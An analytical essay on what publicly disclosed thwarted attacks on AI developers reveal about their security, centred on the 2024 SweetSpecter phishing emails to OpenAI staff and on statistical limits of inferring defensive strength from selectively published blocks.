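# What thwarted attacks disclosed by AI developers reveal about their defenses

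## How AI developers are attacked and where an attack can be stopped

Companies that train advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are targets for thieves and spies, and occasionally one of them announces that it has stopped an attack. The best-known announcement, OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), describes how a suspected China-based group emailed malware to some of the company's staff and how security systems kept the messages out of corporate inboxes. Such an announcement is at best partial evidence that the developer could also stop the next attacker, including a state intelligence service making a serious effort. The developer chooses which events to publish, and "stopped" can mean anything from filtering an email to catching an intruder in the act of removing data.

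### What attackers want

Attackers' main target is a developer's model weights, a very large file of the numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American policy research organization RAND (2024), gives reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights avoids that expense and needs only the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and the computing power to run the model. The developer's monitoring and usage limits no longer apply to the stolen copy.

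Training methods are worth stealing too. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up, that a stolen technique does not give a thief a working model, but it can improve every model they train afterwards if they have the chips, data and engineers to use it. Such knowledge exists in source code, documents, chat messages and employees' memories, and some of it fits into a few sentences. The experts at their workshop ranked human intelligence (bribes, extortion, a friendly conversation at a conference) as the most pressing threat. Passwords and other login credentials are valuable mostly because they give access to other targets.

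The weights of a leading model fill terabytes on guarded servers, so a thief who wants them and controls only one researcher's laptop still has most of the work ahead. A training method is small enough that it may be on that laptop. An announcement that an attacker reached one computer but no model weights could therefore describe an attack that had barely begun or one in which the attacker got what they wanted.

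### One email attack, stage by stage

The usual way to describe an intrusion comes from *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), a paper by analysts at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. It divides an intrusion into a "kill chain" of seven phases: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. The attacker must complete every phase, so the defender can stop the intrusion by blocking any one of them. An attack that uses an email to a researcher at an AI developer follows much the same sequence, with a few stages worth separating.

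An attacker first chooses targets by collecting names, roles and contact addresses from conference proceedings and mailing lists, then writes to a few people whose access would be useful. This is called spear phishing. The message's attachment typically hides a remote access trojan, malware that lets the attacker control the infected computer remotely. Most of this happens on machines the developer doesn't control, so the developer can do little to stop it. Web analytics may show someone combing through the company's site, and firewall rules can block network addresses that defenders already know are malicious.

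The developer's first good chance to stop the attack comes when the message is delivered. *Phishing Guidance* (2023), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners including the NSA and the FBI, recommends checking whether the sending server is authorized to send mail for the domain in the sender's address, and blocking known malicious domains and risky file types at the mail gateway. The server check doesn't stop a message from an ordinary webmail account, because its domain is genuine. Text messages, WhatsApp chats and mail sent to an employee's private mailbox don't pass through the corporate gateway at all.

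If the message arrives, the attack still depends on the employee opening it, and the defense is an employee who has learned to recognize and report such messages. Some attackers use emails that link to a fake login page to steal a password, and here a technical control can replace human judgment. One-time codes sent by text message are a weak defense, because the victim types the code into the fake page and the attacker promptly enters it on the real one. A hardware security key works only with the real site's domain, so the fake page gets nothing usable from it.

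Next, the code in the attachment has to run. Installing software updates promptly closes known flaws that could let it run, but not zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker has not yet discovered or fixed. An allowlist is stricter because it lets the computer run only programs the company has approved. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists allowlisting among the company's controls and notes that it can block malware regardless of how it arrived. Some attackers get around it by misusing software already on the machine.

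Once malware has run, it must establish a foothold by surviving a restart and contacting a server the attacker controls. Antivirus software can catch the installation, and a firewall that blocks the outgoing connection prevents the attacker from controlling the program. If neither defense stops the malware, a human intruder can operate the employee's computer as if sitting at the keyboard.

The first computer an intruder breaks into seldom holds the model weights, so the intruder tries to spread through the network with whatever credentials it finds. Anthropic says it separates networks by sensitivity, admits only approved company-managed devices to systems that contain weights, and requires a second employee to approve access to them. It also says it makes privileged cloud users log in again every hour and rejects sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, even when the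 credentials are valid.

The attacker's last step is to remove the data. Limits on how fast data can leave a sensitive environment make copying terabytes slow and conspicuous, and central monitoring gives staff a chance to notice. These limits don't stop an attacker from taking a ten-page description of a training method.

This is one company's account of its own controls. Anthropic designed them to protect against most non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders, but not states with novel attack chains.

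Email is also only one way to attack a developer, and a mail filter does not stop someone from bribing a contractor. RAND listed 38 ways to try to steal model weights, from compromising suppliers to armed break-ins, and warned that heavy investment against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another.

### What "thwarted" can mean

An attack fails if any one of its stages fails, so a developer can truthfully call it thwarted whichever stage that was. A filter may have dropped the message before anyone saw it, or malware may have run on a laptop but failed to connect to its server. An intruder may also have spent a month in the internal network and left without the weights, but possibly with much other material.

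Even blocks at the same stage can differ a lot, as a case from Lockheed Martin shows. On 3 March 2009 its security staff detected an email to five people with a PDF attached. The PDF exploited a flaw that Adobe had documented two weeks earlier but had not yet patched. The next day, the staff blocked another email from the same sender address because it shared features with the first. On 23 March another email arrived with a new sender, new recipients and a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw unknown to Microsoft, which did not issue a patch for another seven weeks. The staff stopped this email too, because it was sent through webmail from the same internet address as the 4 March email and contained the same backdoor.

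If Lockheed Martin had reported only that it blocked all three attacks, readers would not have learned that the last block depended on the attackers reusing an address. With a new address, the email might well have reached its recipients, and the company would have needed a later control to recognize the old backdoor. Hutchins and colleagues therefore want defenders to study a blocked attack as closely as a successful one and to work out what would have happened if the message had got through. Developers who include the results in their announcements give readers information about several layers of defense. Most of that value is lost if they report only that the filter worked.

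### Attacks on the developer and misuse of its products

Developers regularly publish threat intelligence reports, but most of the cases in them involve people using ChatGPT or Claude against third parties rather than attacking the developers themselves. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 40 networks that OpenAI had disrupted and reported since February 2024 for violating its usage policies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also concerns misuse of Claude, not break-ins at Anthropic, and its cases cover seven areas of harm, including fraud, surveillance and influence operations.

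These reports are evidence of how well a developer monitors its customers. A developer can read what a customer types and close the account, but it can do neither when someone probes its network from outside. The word "disrupt" is also misleading, because it often means cutting off an operation after it has found victims. One Russian espionage operation that Anthropic disrupted had already copied mail from at least eight organizations and taken more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority.

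One case can fall into both categories. OpenAI reports that the group that emailed its staff also used ChatGPT accounts to research software vulnerabilities. Distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers, is harder to classify. It copies abilities without taking the weights, and the culprit may look like any other heavy user. Anthropic classifies it as misuse, while RAND includes it among the ways of attacking model weights. Under either classification, catching distillation reveals something about how a developer monitors its customers but very little about its internal network.

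### Attacker tiers and security levels

Whether blocking an attack is impressive depends on the attacker. RAND sorts attacks into five tiers of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind them. Each tier has a corresponding security level, SL1 to SL5, which describes a system that should withstand attacks in that tier.

| Attacker tier | Rough size of the operation | Matching security level |
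|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: can likely thwart most moderate-effort or untargeted professional attacks |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | SL3: can likely thwart syndicates or insiders |
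| OC4: standard operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | SL4: can likely thwart most such operations |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most such operations |

The hedges in the right-hand column are RAND's own, and they increase toward the bottom, as do the security requirements. RAND's benchmarks include two independent layers of security for SL3, four for SL4 and eight for SL5, because RAND assumes a strong attacker will defeat some of them. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay by Nevo, the RAND study's first author, proposes a national effort to reach it.

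The tiers classify operations rather than the groups behind them, which is easy to miss when a developer names a state-linked group as the culprit. A state service may spend years and a lot of money on one target, and send another a simple email in case someone opens it. RAND places even capable hacker groups in OC2 when they run untargeted or low-priority attacks. Stopping a famous group's routine email therefore doesn't prove that a developer could stop the same group's best work.

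A sophisticated attack has also become weaker evidence of a powerful sponsor. Anthropic found a hacktivist with stolen access keys, several profit-seeking individuals and a state spy each running campaigns that would have taken many skilled operators a year earlier. It concluded that sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind an operation. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted RAND's 2024 definitions, including the budgets, unchanged. If Anthropic is right, $10,000 now buys a more dangerous attack than it did in 2024, and a defense that once met SL2 may no longer do so.

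### Five questions to ask of a reported attack

Announcements of blocked attacks vary so much in detail that it helps to put the same questions to each of them.

1. Who attacked, and with what skill? The useful answer describes the effort behind this particular operation: whether it used a zero-day, how closely the attackers had studied their targets, how long they kept trying. A group's name is a poor substitute.

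2. At which stage did the attack stop? The answer shows which control worked and what the attacker had already obtained by then. It also shows which later controls the attack never reached, and about those the event provides no evidence at all.

3. Who noticed? A developer's own monitoring may have raised the alarm, or an outside company may have had to call. A filter can also discard a malicious message without anyone learning that a state was behind it. Detection is a skill separate from blocking, and the attacks that matter most are the hardest to see: national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

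4. How did the event become public, and after how long? A developer that volunteers a story has chosen the story and its timing. A leak, a lawsuit or a legal duty to report can bring out events that the developer would have preferred to keep quiet. A long delay may have a good reason, such as an investigation still under way, but for all that time outsiders were judging the developer's security without the information.

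5. Can an outsider check the account? Investigators can compare technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file, with what other victims recorded. A second organization that saw the same attack can confirm that it took place. Confirming that it failed is much harder, because the evidence for that lies in the developer's own logs.

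## The phishing emails sent to OpenAI staff in May 2024

In May 2024 someone posing as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem emailed a handful of OpenAI employees a file that would have installed spying software. Two accounts of the blocked attack are public, one from an outside company and one from OpenAI, so readers can compare them. Proofpoint's *Security Brief*, which the email security company published that month, describes the emails and the malware without naming the target. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), the October threat report that contains the SweetSpecter case study, identifies the target and gives the outcome.

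### What the emails contained

The sender used a free email account and wrote to fewer than ten people. According to Dark Reading's *US AI Experts Targeted in SugarGh0st RAT Campaign* (2024), the message asked recipients to answer a user's questions about an AI tool or pass them on to technical staff. The questions were supposedly in the attachment, which gave recipients a reason to open it or, if they couldn't help, to forward it to an engineer, who would then have received the malware from a colleague.

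The attachment was called "some problems.zip". It held a Windows shortcut, a type of file that normally opens a program or document but can also carry a command of its own. Proofpoint traced what would have happened after a double-click:

1. The shortcut put a JavaScript program on the computer and ran it.
2. The script opened a Word document. OpenAI says it listed what looked like error and service messages from ChatGPT, so the victim would have seen roughly what the email promised.
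3. While the victim read, the script installed a small tool that lets scripts call Windows functions directly.
4. With those functions it ran a block of machine instructions that decrypted and unpacked a remote access trojan called SugarGh0st.
5. An entry in the Windows registry made the malware start again after a reboot.

Cisco's threat research group, Talos, had described SugarGh0st on 30 November 2023, after finding signs of attacks on Uzbekistan's foreign ministry and on users in South Korea. It is a customized version of Gh0st RAT, an older trojan whose source code has been public since 2008. The sample Talos analyzed tried to reach its control server every ten seconds. Its operator could record keystrokes, take screenshots, look through the webcam, copy files, run any command and wipe the event logs an investigator would check. The version in the OpenAI emails accepted fewer commands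 but still recorded keystrokes and sent out data. On a researcher's laptop, it could probably have stolen documents and collected passwords for internal systems.

The attackers had barely updated their tools. Proofpoint found that the shortcut was nearly identical to ones Talos had already made public, including the forged timestamps. The main changes were a new control server, the shorter list of commands and a registry entry spelled CTFM0N.exe, with a zero where the older version had the letter O. Talos had also listed signatures for ClamAV, a free antivirus program, including one for the malicious shortcut. Defenders therefore had more than five months to prepare for similar files.

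### From Proofpoint's brief to OpenAI's report

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2023 | Cisco Talos publishes its description of SugarGh0st |
| March 2024 | Someone registers the control domain that the malware in the OpenAI emails uses |
| 8 May 2024 | Proofpoint first observes the zip file and its contents |
| 16 May 2024 | Proofpoint publishes its brief |
| May 2024, exact day not public | OpenAI receives a tip about the emails |
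| 21 June 2024 | Cisco Talos gives the operators of SugarGh0st a name, SneakyChef |
| 9 October 2024 | OpenAI reveals that its staff were the targets |

In May, Proofpoint said only that the recipients all appeared to be directly connected to one leading American AI organization. Axios noted in *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) that Proofpoint had not named the company. OpenAI identified itself as the company in October and included in its case study a redacted copy of the email, provided by Proofpoint.

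The two accounts agree about the emails and the malware, but each company had information the other lacked. Proofpoint did not report the outcome, but it assessed the method, writing that SugarGh0st campaigns "do not leverage technically sophisticated malware or attack chains", though it called them extremely targeted. OpenAI knew the outcome but did not rate the attack's difficulty. It concluded that sharing intelligence helps companies "stay ahead of sophisticated adversaries". The word "sophisticated" may fairly describe the group, but someone who reads only OpenAI's account could easily think it describes the email.

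OpenAI also reported facts that were not in Proofpoint's brief. The attackers had written to employees' personal accounts as well as their corporate ones, and they were phishing governments around the world at the same time. OpenAI learned of the emails from "a credible source" whose security team had seen the group sending them. The Washington Times (2024) noted that OpenAI did not identify this source. Proofpoint is an obvious candidate. Another is Yahoo, whose security team Proofpoint thanked for its help and which, as a webmail provider, can see attacks on or from its users' mailboxes.

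### How the emails led to ChatGPT accounts

OpenAI's investigators found and banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that used the same infrastructure as the emails, but did not publish what the shared element was. In investigations of this kind, a company usually searches its own login and registration records for internet addresses and domains that the attacker controls. Proofpoint's brief had listed a control domain, a server address and a hosting network, which gave OpenAI places to start. Another possible link is an email address. In a later case, described in OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), at least one address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages for a group that security companies were tracking.

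OpenAI gave twelve examples of what the SweetSpecter accounts had asked for. The users asked how to find software still vulnerable to Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging program, and how to use a database attack tool to plant a backdoor on a server. They asked for ways into the infrastructure of a well-known car manufacturer. They also asked which themes would interest government employees and which attachment names would not be blocked. OpenAI judged that its models gave them only what they could have found in public sources. None of the examples concerns OpenAI's own staff or systems, so there is no public evidence that the group used ChatGPT to prepare its attack on OpenAI.

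An attacker who is also a customer leaves traces in both the phishing emails and the account activity, and OpenAI's staff deserve credit for connecting them. Less flatteringly, they found the accounts only after a tip about the emails. OpenAI wrote in its summary that the group "was detected following a tip from a credible source". It did not say how long the accounts had been active or whether its monitoring for misuse had already flagged any of them.

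### Who attacked, and how hard they tried

OpenAI calls the group "suspected China-based", and the published evidence supports about that much confidence. In November 2023 Cisco Talos had only low confidence that the operators spoke Chinese. It based this on Chinese names in the metadata of two decoy documents, the popularity of Gh0st RAT among Chinese-speaking groups and the choice of targets. Talos had raised its confidence to medium by June 2024, after finding more decoys aimed at foreign ministries, including those of Angola and Latvia. Proofpoint had seen similar language traces but had no further intelligence, and could not tie the campaign to a specific state objective with high confidence. OpenAI's attribution depends on an assessment by an unnamed credible source, which outsiders can't examine.

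Proofpoint thought the attackers were probably after non-public information about generative AI, since they wrote to AI specialists about an AI tool and asked for technical staff. It also noted that the campaign coincided with an 8 May Reuters report about American plans to limit Chinese access to such technology. The timing is weak evidence of a motive, because Proofpoint saw the malicious files on the day the report came out, and their control domain had been registered in March.

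The name "SweetSpecter" refers to two things, which makes the attacker harder to identify. Proofpoint uses UNK_SweetSpecter for the people behind the emails, and the UNK prefix marks groups it has not observed enough to classify. *Operation Diplomatic Specter*, a report by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, describes SweetSpecter as a backdoor that a group aligned with the Chinese state used in long-running espionage against at least seven government entities. OpenAI's report links to Unit 42's research and describes SweetSpecter's earlier targets in almost the same words.

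The backdoor shares code with SugarGh0st, which is why Unit 42 chose a similar name. The shared code doesn't establish that the same people used both, especially as anyone can get Gh0st RAT's source code. The published control servers also differ, and the spies that Unit 42 followed repeatedly got in through flaws in Microsoft Exchange mail servers. FortiGuard Labs' *Sweet Specter* nevertheless lists the backdoors Unit 42 described among the tools of the group that emailed OpenAI.

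This matters because a reader who treats the two groups as one could conclude that OpenAI had repelled one of China's more capable espionage teams. In September 2025, Unit 42 renamed its group Phantom Taurus and described covert, long-term operations with custom tools and techniques that few or no other groups use. Even if the two groups are the same, the emails to OpenAI contained none of that custom malware.

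The emails took little visible effort. The attackers used a free mail account, a new domain and a lightly edited trojan, and sent fewer than ten messages. Almost all the recipients' addresses in the SugarGh0st campaigns that Proofpoint saw appeared to be publicly available. One capable person could probably have prepared this in a few weeks, which is close to RAND's description of OC2, the second-lowest tier. But the attackers chose the recipients with some care, and Axios called such a narrow campaign rare. OC2 would be too low if the emails were part of a larger operation that outsiders never saw.

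### Where the attack stopped

OpenAI's security team contacted the employees it believed the group had targeted and found that existing controls had kept the emails out of their corporate accounts, so no employee had to decide how to respond to them there.

OpenAI did not explain why the emails to employees' personal accounts failed. It calls the attempts on both corporate and personal addresses unsuccessful, and at the end of the case study it says that its security mechanisms blocked the emails before they reached "employee inboxes", without the word "corporate". The corporate filter could not have stopped messages to private mailboxes, and OpenAI described no other control that would have. The webmail provider may have caught them, or the employees may have ignored them or opened them on Macs, where this trojan does not run. OpenAI may know what happened from talking to its staff. An infected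 home computer could have given the attackers a work password or a look at work messages, and the company's security staff probably did not monitor such machines.

OpenAI did not say which control blocked the emails sent to corporate accounts, and outsiders can't tell. Each possibility would reveal something different about its defenses. A check of the sending server would not have stopped emails from a genuine webmail account. A rule against zip files that contain shortcuts would have worked whoever the sender was, but an attacker can get around it by sending a link or another kind of file. A signature based on Talos's publication might also have recognized malware nearly identical to what Talos had described, but not a new trojan. The most impressive possibility is a system that opens attachments in an isolated test environment and monitors what they do, because it can catch malware that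 no one has seen before.

Readers of OpenAI's case study also can't tell what would have happened if the filter had failed. The employees might have recognized the trick, or security controls on their laptops might have blocked the script or its connection to the control server. OpenAI's investigators had the malicious files, so they could have run the trojan on an isolated copy of a standard company laptop and reported which control, if any, stopped it. Hutchins and colleagues recommended this kind of analysis in 2011. OpenAI may well have done it, but the published case study contains no such result.

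OpenAI described one set of emails and did not say whether the group tried other routes, such as text messages, cloud accounts or internet-facing servers. The operators may have been active before May, since Cisco Talos recorded lookups of the new control domain until 21 April, more than two weeks before Proofpoint saw the files. Those lookups could have come from other victims or from the attackers' own tests. Talos also found that SneakyChef kept using an older control domain and deploying new samples for months after it was exposed in November 2023. A group that persisted after being exposed might well have tried OpenAI again, with a different message or better malware.

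### Who noticed and who can check

An outside security team noticed the campaign and told OpenAI. OpenAI's wording suggests that its staff learned the filter had blocked the emails when they followed up the tip, though an automatic alert or a suspicious employee could have come first. Without either, the filter may have discarded the messages along with other junk mail, unnoticed by staff. That matters for a company that expects determined attackers, because a security team that doesn't know a particular group is interested in the company has no reason to search its records for that group's other attempts.

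OpenAI disclosed its part of the story voluntarily, but only after Proofpoint had published most of the rest. Five months passed between the emails and OpenAI's October report. OpenAI did not explain the delay. There could be innocent reasons, since it had the ChatGPT accounts to investigate and had published its previous threat report in May. The October report also came three months after the press revealed a 2023 breach of an internal OpenAI forum that the company had not made public, so good news about its security was welcome.

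However, OpenAI did not promote the case very hard. OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024), which announced the report, does not mention the phishing. The report lists the attack on staff last among its main findings, after several about influence operations and misuse of ChatGPT. This suggests that OpenAI's main aim was not to advertise its defenses.

Outsiders can check much of the story. Proofpoint published the control domain, the server address and digital fingerprints of the files, so other organizations could search their own mail and network records for them. Talos had independently seen the same domain. OpenAI's case study included none of these technical details, but it linked to Proofpoint's brief. Together, this evidence confirms that the emails were real and shows what they would have installed.

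It is harder to confirm that the attack failed. Talos reported no lookups of the control domain after 21 April, which is consistent with a May campaign that infected nobody. This is weak evidence, because Cisco sees only the lookups from networks that use its service, and OpenAI's may not be one of them. Confirmation would require checking OpenAI's mail logs and its employees' computers, and the company has not published an outside review of either for this case.

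### How the press reported it

Fiegerman (2024) reported the attack for Bloomberg in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* and kept most of the qualifications. The article quotes OpenAI's sentence about corporate email and treats the case mainly as a sign that foreign groups want American AI secrets. It also mentions that the Chinese government has repeatedly denied allegations of cyberattacks from China.

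Other outlets were less careful. OpenAI suspected that the group was based in China, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says China-Backed Phishing Attempt Targeted Employees* and Firstpost's *OpenAI claims to have foiled China-backed election interference, phishing attacks* (2024) both called the phishing China-backed in their headlines. Firstpost also wrote in its summary that OpenAI's security measures had "proved effective" against more than 20 attempts to spread election disinformation. Most of those cases did not involve OpenAI's internal security, and many were not about elections. The Washington Times repeated the company's statement that the phishing of both personal and corporate addresses had failed, without asking how OpenAI could know about the personal ones.

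Some coverage was hardly about the attack on OpenAI. Rigby's *OpenAI Confirms Threat Actors Use ChatGPT to Write Malware* summarized an article from the news site BleepingComputer about the criminal use of chatbots. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese and Iranian hackers use ChatGPT and LLM tools to create malware* described SweetSpecter as a phishing method and dated Talos's findings to November 2024, a month after OpenAI's report. Readers of these articles would have learned very little about how well OpenAI protects itself, and some of what they learned would have been wrong.

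### How much credit OpenAI deserves

The block deserves credit even though the malware was old. Proofpoint warned, based on the campaign, that even highly targeted phishing may depend on commodity tools to get in. A much more skilled group described by Unit 42 used Exchange flaws that dated from 2021. Capable attackers often begin with familiar, low-effort methods, so a developer that reliably stops such attempts forces them to commit more resources. The email also had a believable story, and because the filter blocked it, employees didn't have to recognize the deception themselves.

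OpenAI's handling of the tip also counts in its favor. Its staff acted on an outsider's warning, found the intended victims, and traced the attackers' activity in the company's own product. They published enough detail for readers to connect the case with Proofpoint's. A company with poor working relationships in the security industry might never have heard about the emails.

Blocking the emails doesn't show how OpenAI would cope with an attacker who got past the mail filter. The only part of the attack with a documented outcome did not test the controls on laptops, internal accounts or model weights. Researchers had described the malware in detail months earlier, and many companies with ordinary security would probably have stopped the same attachment. The block is therefore limited evidence of how well OpenAI could defend itself against a state.

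## How much one blocked attack says about a defense

The emails to OpenAI's staff were an easy test, and probability theory can show how much passing one should change an outsider's opinion of a defense. The calculation requires figures that developers rarely publish, such as the share of attacks their controls stop, so the examples below use invented percentages. The real percentages could differ a lot without changing the pattern.

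### Comparing a strong defense with a weak one

Suppose an outsider thinks a developer's defense is equally likely to be strong or weak. The developer then blocks a crude attack, such as a phishing email with well-known malware. If a strong defense blocks 99% of such attacks and a weak one blocks 90%, the block was 0.99 ÷ 0.90 = 1.1 times as probable with a strong defense. Multiplying the earlier odds of 1 to 1 by this number, called the likelihood ratio, gives new odds of 1.1 to 1. The probability that the defense is strong therefore rises from 50% to about 52%.

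Now suppose skilled attackers spend months preparing an intrusion that a strong defense would stop half the time and a weak one only one time in ten. The likelihood ratio of a block is 5, which raises the outsider's belief that the defense is strong from 50% to 83%. The block is good evidence even though a strong defense often fails against these attackers, because a weak one would rarely stop them.

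| Attack | Strong defense blocks | Weak defense blocks | Belief in a strong defense after a block | Belief after a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 99% | 90% | 52% | 9% |
| Skilled | 50% | 10% | 83% | 36% |

The last column shows that a crude attack can be very informative if it succeeds. A strong defense would almost never let one through, so a single success lowers the outsider's confidence that the defense is strong from 50% to 9%.

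The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo would say that the crude attack was not a severe test. In Mayo's *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), a claim passes a severe test only if the test would probably have exposed any flaws in the claim. The crude attack had a 10% chance of exposing a weak defense, and the skilled one had a 90% chance. Mayo calls a result "bad evidence, no test" if the method was practically guaranteed to produce it whether or not the claim is true.

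Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that a long record without incidents can't establish security. A failure shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it will never fail. Herley used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but that doesn't make it a good password. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as scientific theories do. Under both arguments, evidence can still make a security claim more or less likely to be true. But they suggest that a developer should name the attackers and the period its claim covers, because nobody can test a claim to be "secure" without limits.

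The simple comparison also leaves out defenses that are strong in one place and weak in another. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) discusses someone who sees one white swan and compares the hypothesis that all swans are black with the hypothesis that 90% are white. The sighting rules out the first, so it overwhelmingly favors the second, but the second has hardly been tested, since the true share could just as well be 30%. A blocked email raises the same problem. Suppose an outsider thinks three cases equally likely: a defense that is strong throughout, one that is weak throughout, and one with an excellent mail filter and little behind it. If the excellent filter also blocks 99% of crude emails, a block raises the probability that the defense is strong throughout from 33% to 34%.

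### When a developer publishes only its blocks

So far the outsider has learned the result of one particular attack, but a developer may choose which of many attacks to disclose. Suppose 20 equally difficult attacks hit each of two developers in a year, and both developers publish only the attacks they block. The first blocks 95% of the attacks against it and the second blocks 50%, so on average one attack succeeds against the first and ten succeed against the second.

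The weaker developer has nothing to publish only if all 20 attacks succeed, which has a probability of 0.5^20, or about one in a million. The stronger developer is even more likely to have a block to report. The likelihood ratio is therefore almost exactly 1, so the existence of a report barely helps an outsider tell the two apart. Even a developer that stopped only one attack in ten would have a block to report 88% of the time.

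Selective disclosure can also weaken impressive evidence. Blocking the skilled intrusion in the first example had a likelihood ratio of 5. If 20 such attacks take place and the developer announces one that it blocked, a strong defense would almost certainly have blocked at least one, and a weak defense would have had an 88% chance of doing so. The ratio drops to 1.14, and the outsider's belief that the defense is strong reaches 53% instead of 83%.

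Published reports can mislead through selection even if every statement in them is true. Mayo quotes the statistician Ronald Fisher, who traced the idea that statistics can prove anything to the practice of presenting only selected data. One of Mayo's examples is a set of cancer trials that began at Duke University in 2007 and signed up over 100 patients. The researchers had built a model to predict which chemotherapy would help which patient. A student warned that they had removed more than half of the original samples and kept those that fitted the model best. When researchers at another cancer center applied the method and kept the test data separate, it predicted no better than chance.

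The arithmetic is the same whatever a company's reason for keeping quiet about successful intrusions, because an outsider sees only the cases that remain.

Statisticians disagree about whether selection changes the evidence. Many Bayesians accept the likelihood principle, under which the evidence depends only on how probable the observed data are under each hypothesis. Mayo cites van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, who accept that their Bayesian measure of evidence is the same whether or not a test was severe. Mayo objects that, by such a measure, the evidence for a claim can be strong even if nobody has seriously tried to find flaws in the claim.

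The two sides should be able to agree about announcements of blocked attacks. A careful Bayesian would treat the observation as "the developer published a block", and the probability of that depends on how many attacks the developer could choose from. This gives the ratio near 1 calculated above. Mayo's test leads to the same conclusion, because the weaker developer was practically certain to find a block to publish. It would be a mistake to treat the published case as a random draw.

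### Many attempts and few observations

A blocking rate that sounds high can be too low for a company that many groups attack. A developer that stops 95% of attempts has about an 8% chance (0.95^50) of stopping 50 independent attempts in a row, and a 92% chance that at least one succeeds. It would have to block 98.6% of attempts to have an even chance of stopping all 50, and 99.8% to have a 90% chance.

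A second layer of defense that independently catches 95% of what gets past the first would cut the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts from 92% to 12%. This is why RAND demands several independent layers. But controls that look separate may depend on the same administrator's password, and an attacker who steals it defeats both at once.

Outsiders can't measure rates this high from a few published cases. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a small pilot study finds no side effects, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the standard calculation. If ten independent attacks each have a probability *p* of succeeding, the probability that all ten fail is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. This equals 5% when *p* is about 26%, so after ten failures the 95% upper bound on the success rate is still about one in four.

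| Independent attempts, none successful | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |

Above about 30 attempts, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.

Mayo's idea of severity also applies to these bounds. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) explains that after a hypothesis passes a test, a severe tester asks which values the data support. After ten failed attacks, the claim that fewer than 26% of such attacks succeed has passed with a severity of 95%. The claim that fewer than 5% succeed has passed with a severity of only 40%, because ten attacks would often all fail even if the true rate were 5%.

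These calculations treat each attempt as an independent test of similar difficulty. The messages to OpenAI's staff, fewer than ten in all, belonged to one campaign and carried the same malware, so a filter that recognized one corporate email would probably have recognized the others. They are closer to one test than to ten, and a single failed attempt leaves an upper bound of 95% on the attack's success rate.

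### Attempts that nobody noticed

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking of any study that found no harm how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The same questions apply to a developer that reports no successful intrusions.

Experienced intruders can stay hidden for months. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, an annual report from Google's incident response business, the median time between a break-in and its discovery was 14 days in 2025, and 122 days for espionage. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that organizations that discovered the intruders themselves took about nine days. Some groups avoid notice by using tools already on the network, imitating administrators and deleting traces. The figures come from Mandiant's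 own investigations, so they leave out intrusions that nobody has discovered yet, and the true delays are probably longer.

Theft of model weights is especially easy to miss because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place. Herley's argument that failures reveal insecurity depends on people recognizing a bad outcome when it happens. A developer whose weights a foreign intelligence service had secretly copied could have the same evidence about its security as one that had kept every attacker out.

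A worse defense can look better because it detects fewer attacks. Gandal, Riordan and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Cybersecurity Precautions on Incidents in Israeli Enterprises*, analyzed survey answers from 993 Israeli firms, of which 46% had handled an attack or incident in the previous year. In the raw data, firms with more precautions reported more incidents. They think this is mainly because many firms buy protection after an attack, but they also warn that firms that invest little in security may not know they have been attacked.

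To separate cause from effect, Gandal and colleagues used firms' answers about whether they had fully implemented the government's cybersecurity directives, which most had probably done before the incidents in the survey. The relationship between precautions and incidents then reversed. For large firms outside high-tech industries and without much internet presence, four basic precautions (strong passwords, prompt updates, backups and malware detection) cut the estimated probability of an incident from 69% to 21%. Firms that follow government directives may be more careful in other ways too, so the precautions may not explain the whole drop. The survey also asked whether firms had to "handle" an attack, which could include attempts they stopped.

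In *SoK*, a review of research on cyber risk, Woods and Böhme write that simple statistics can link higher security spending to more break-ins until researchers account for the threats each organization faces. Counting the attacks that each AI developer reports would therefore be a poor way to rank their defenses. The developer with the longest list may be the most attractive target or have the best monitoring.

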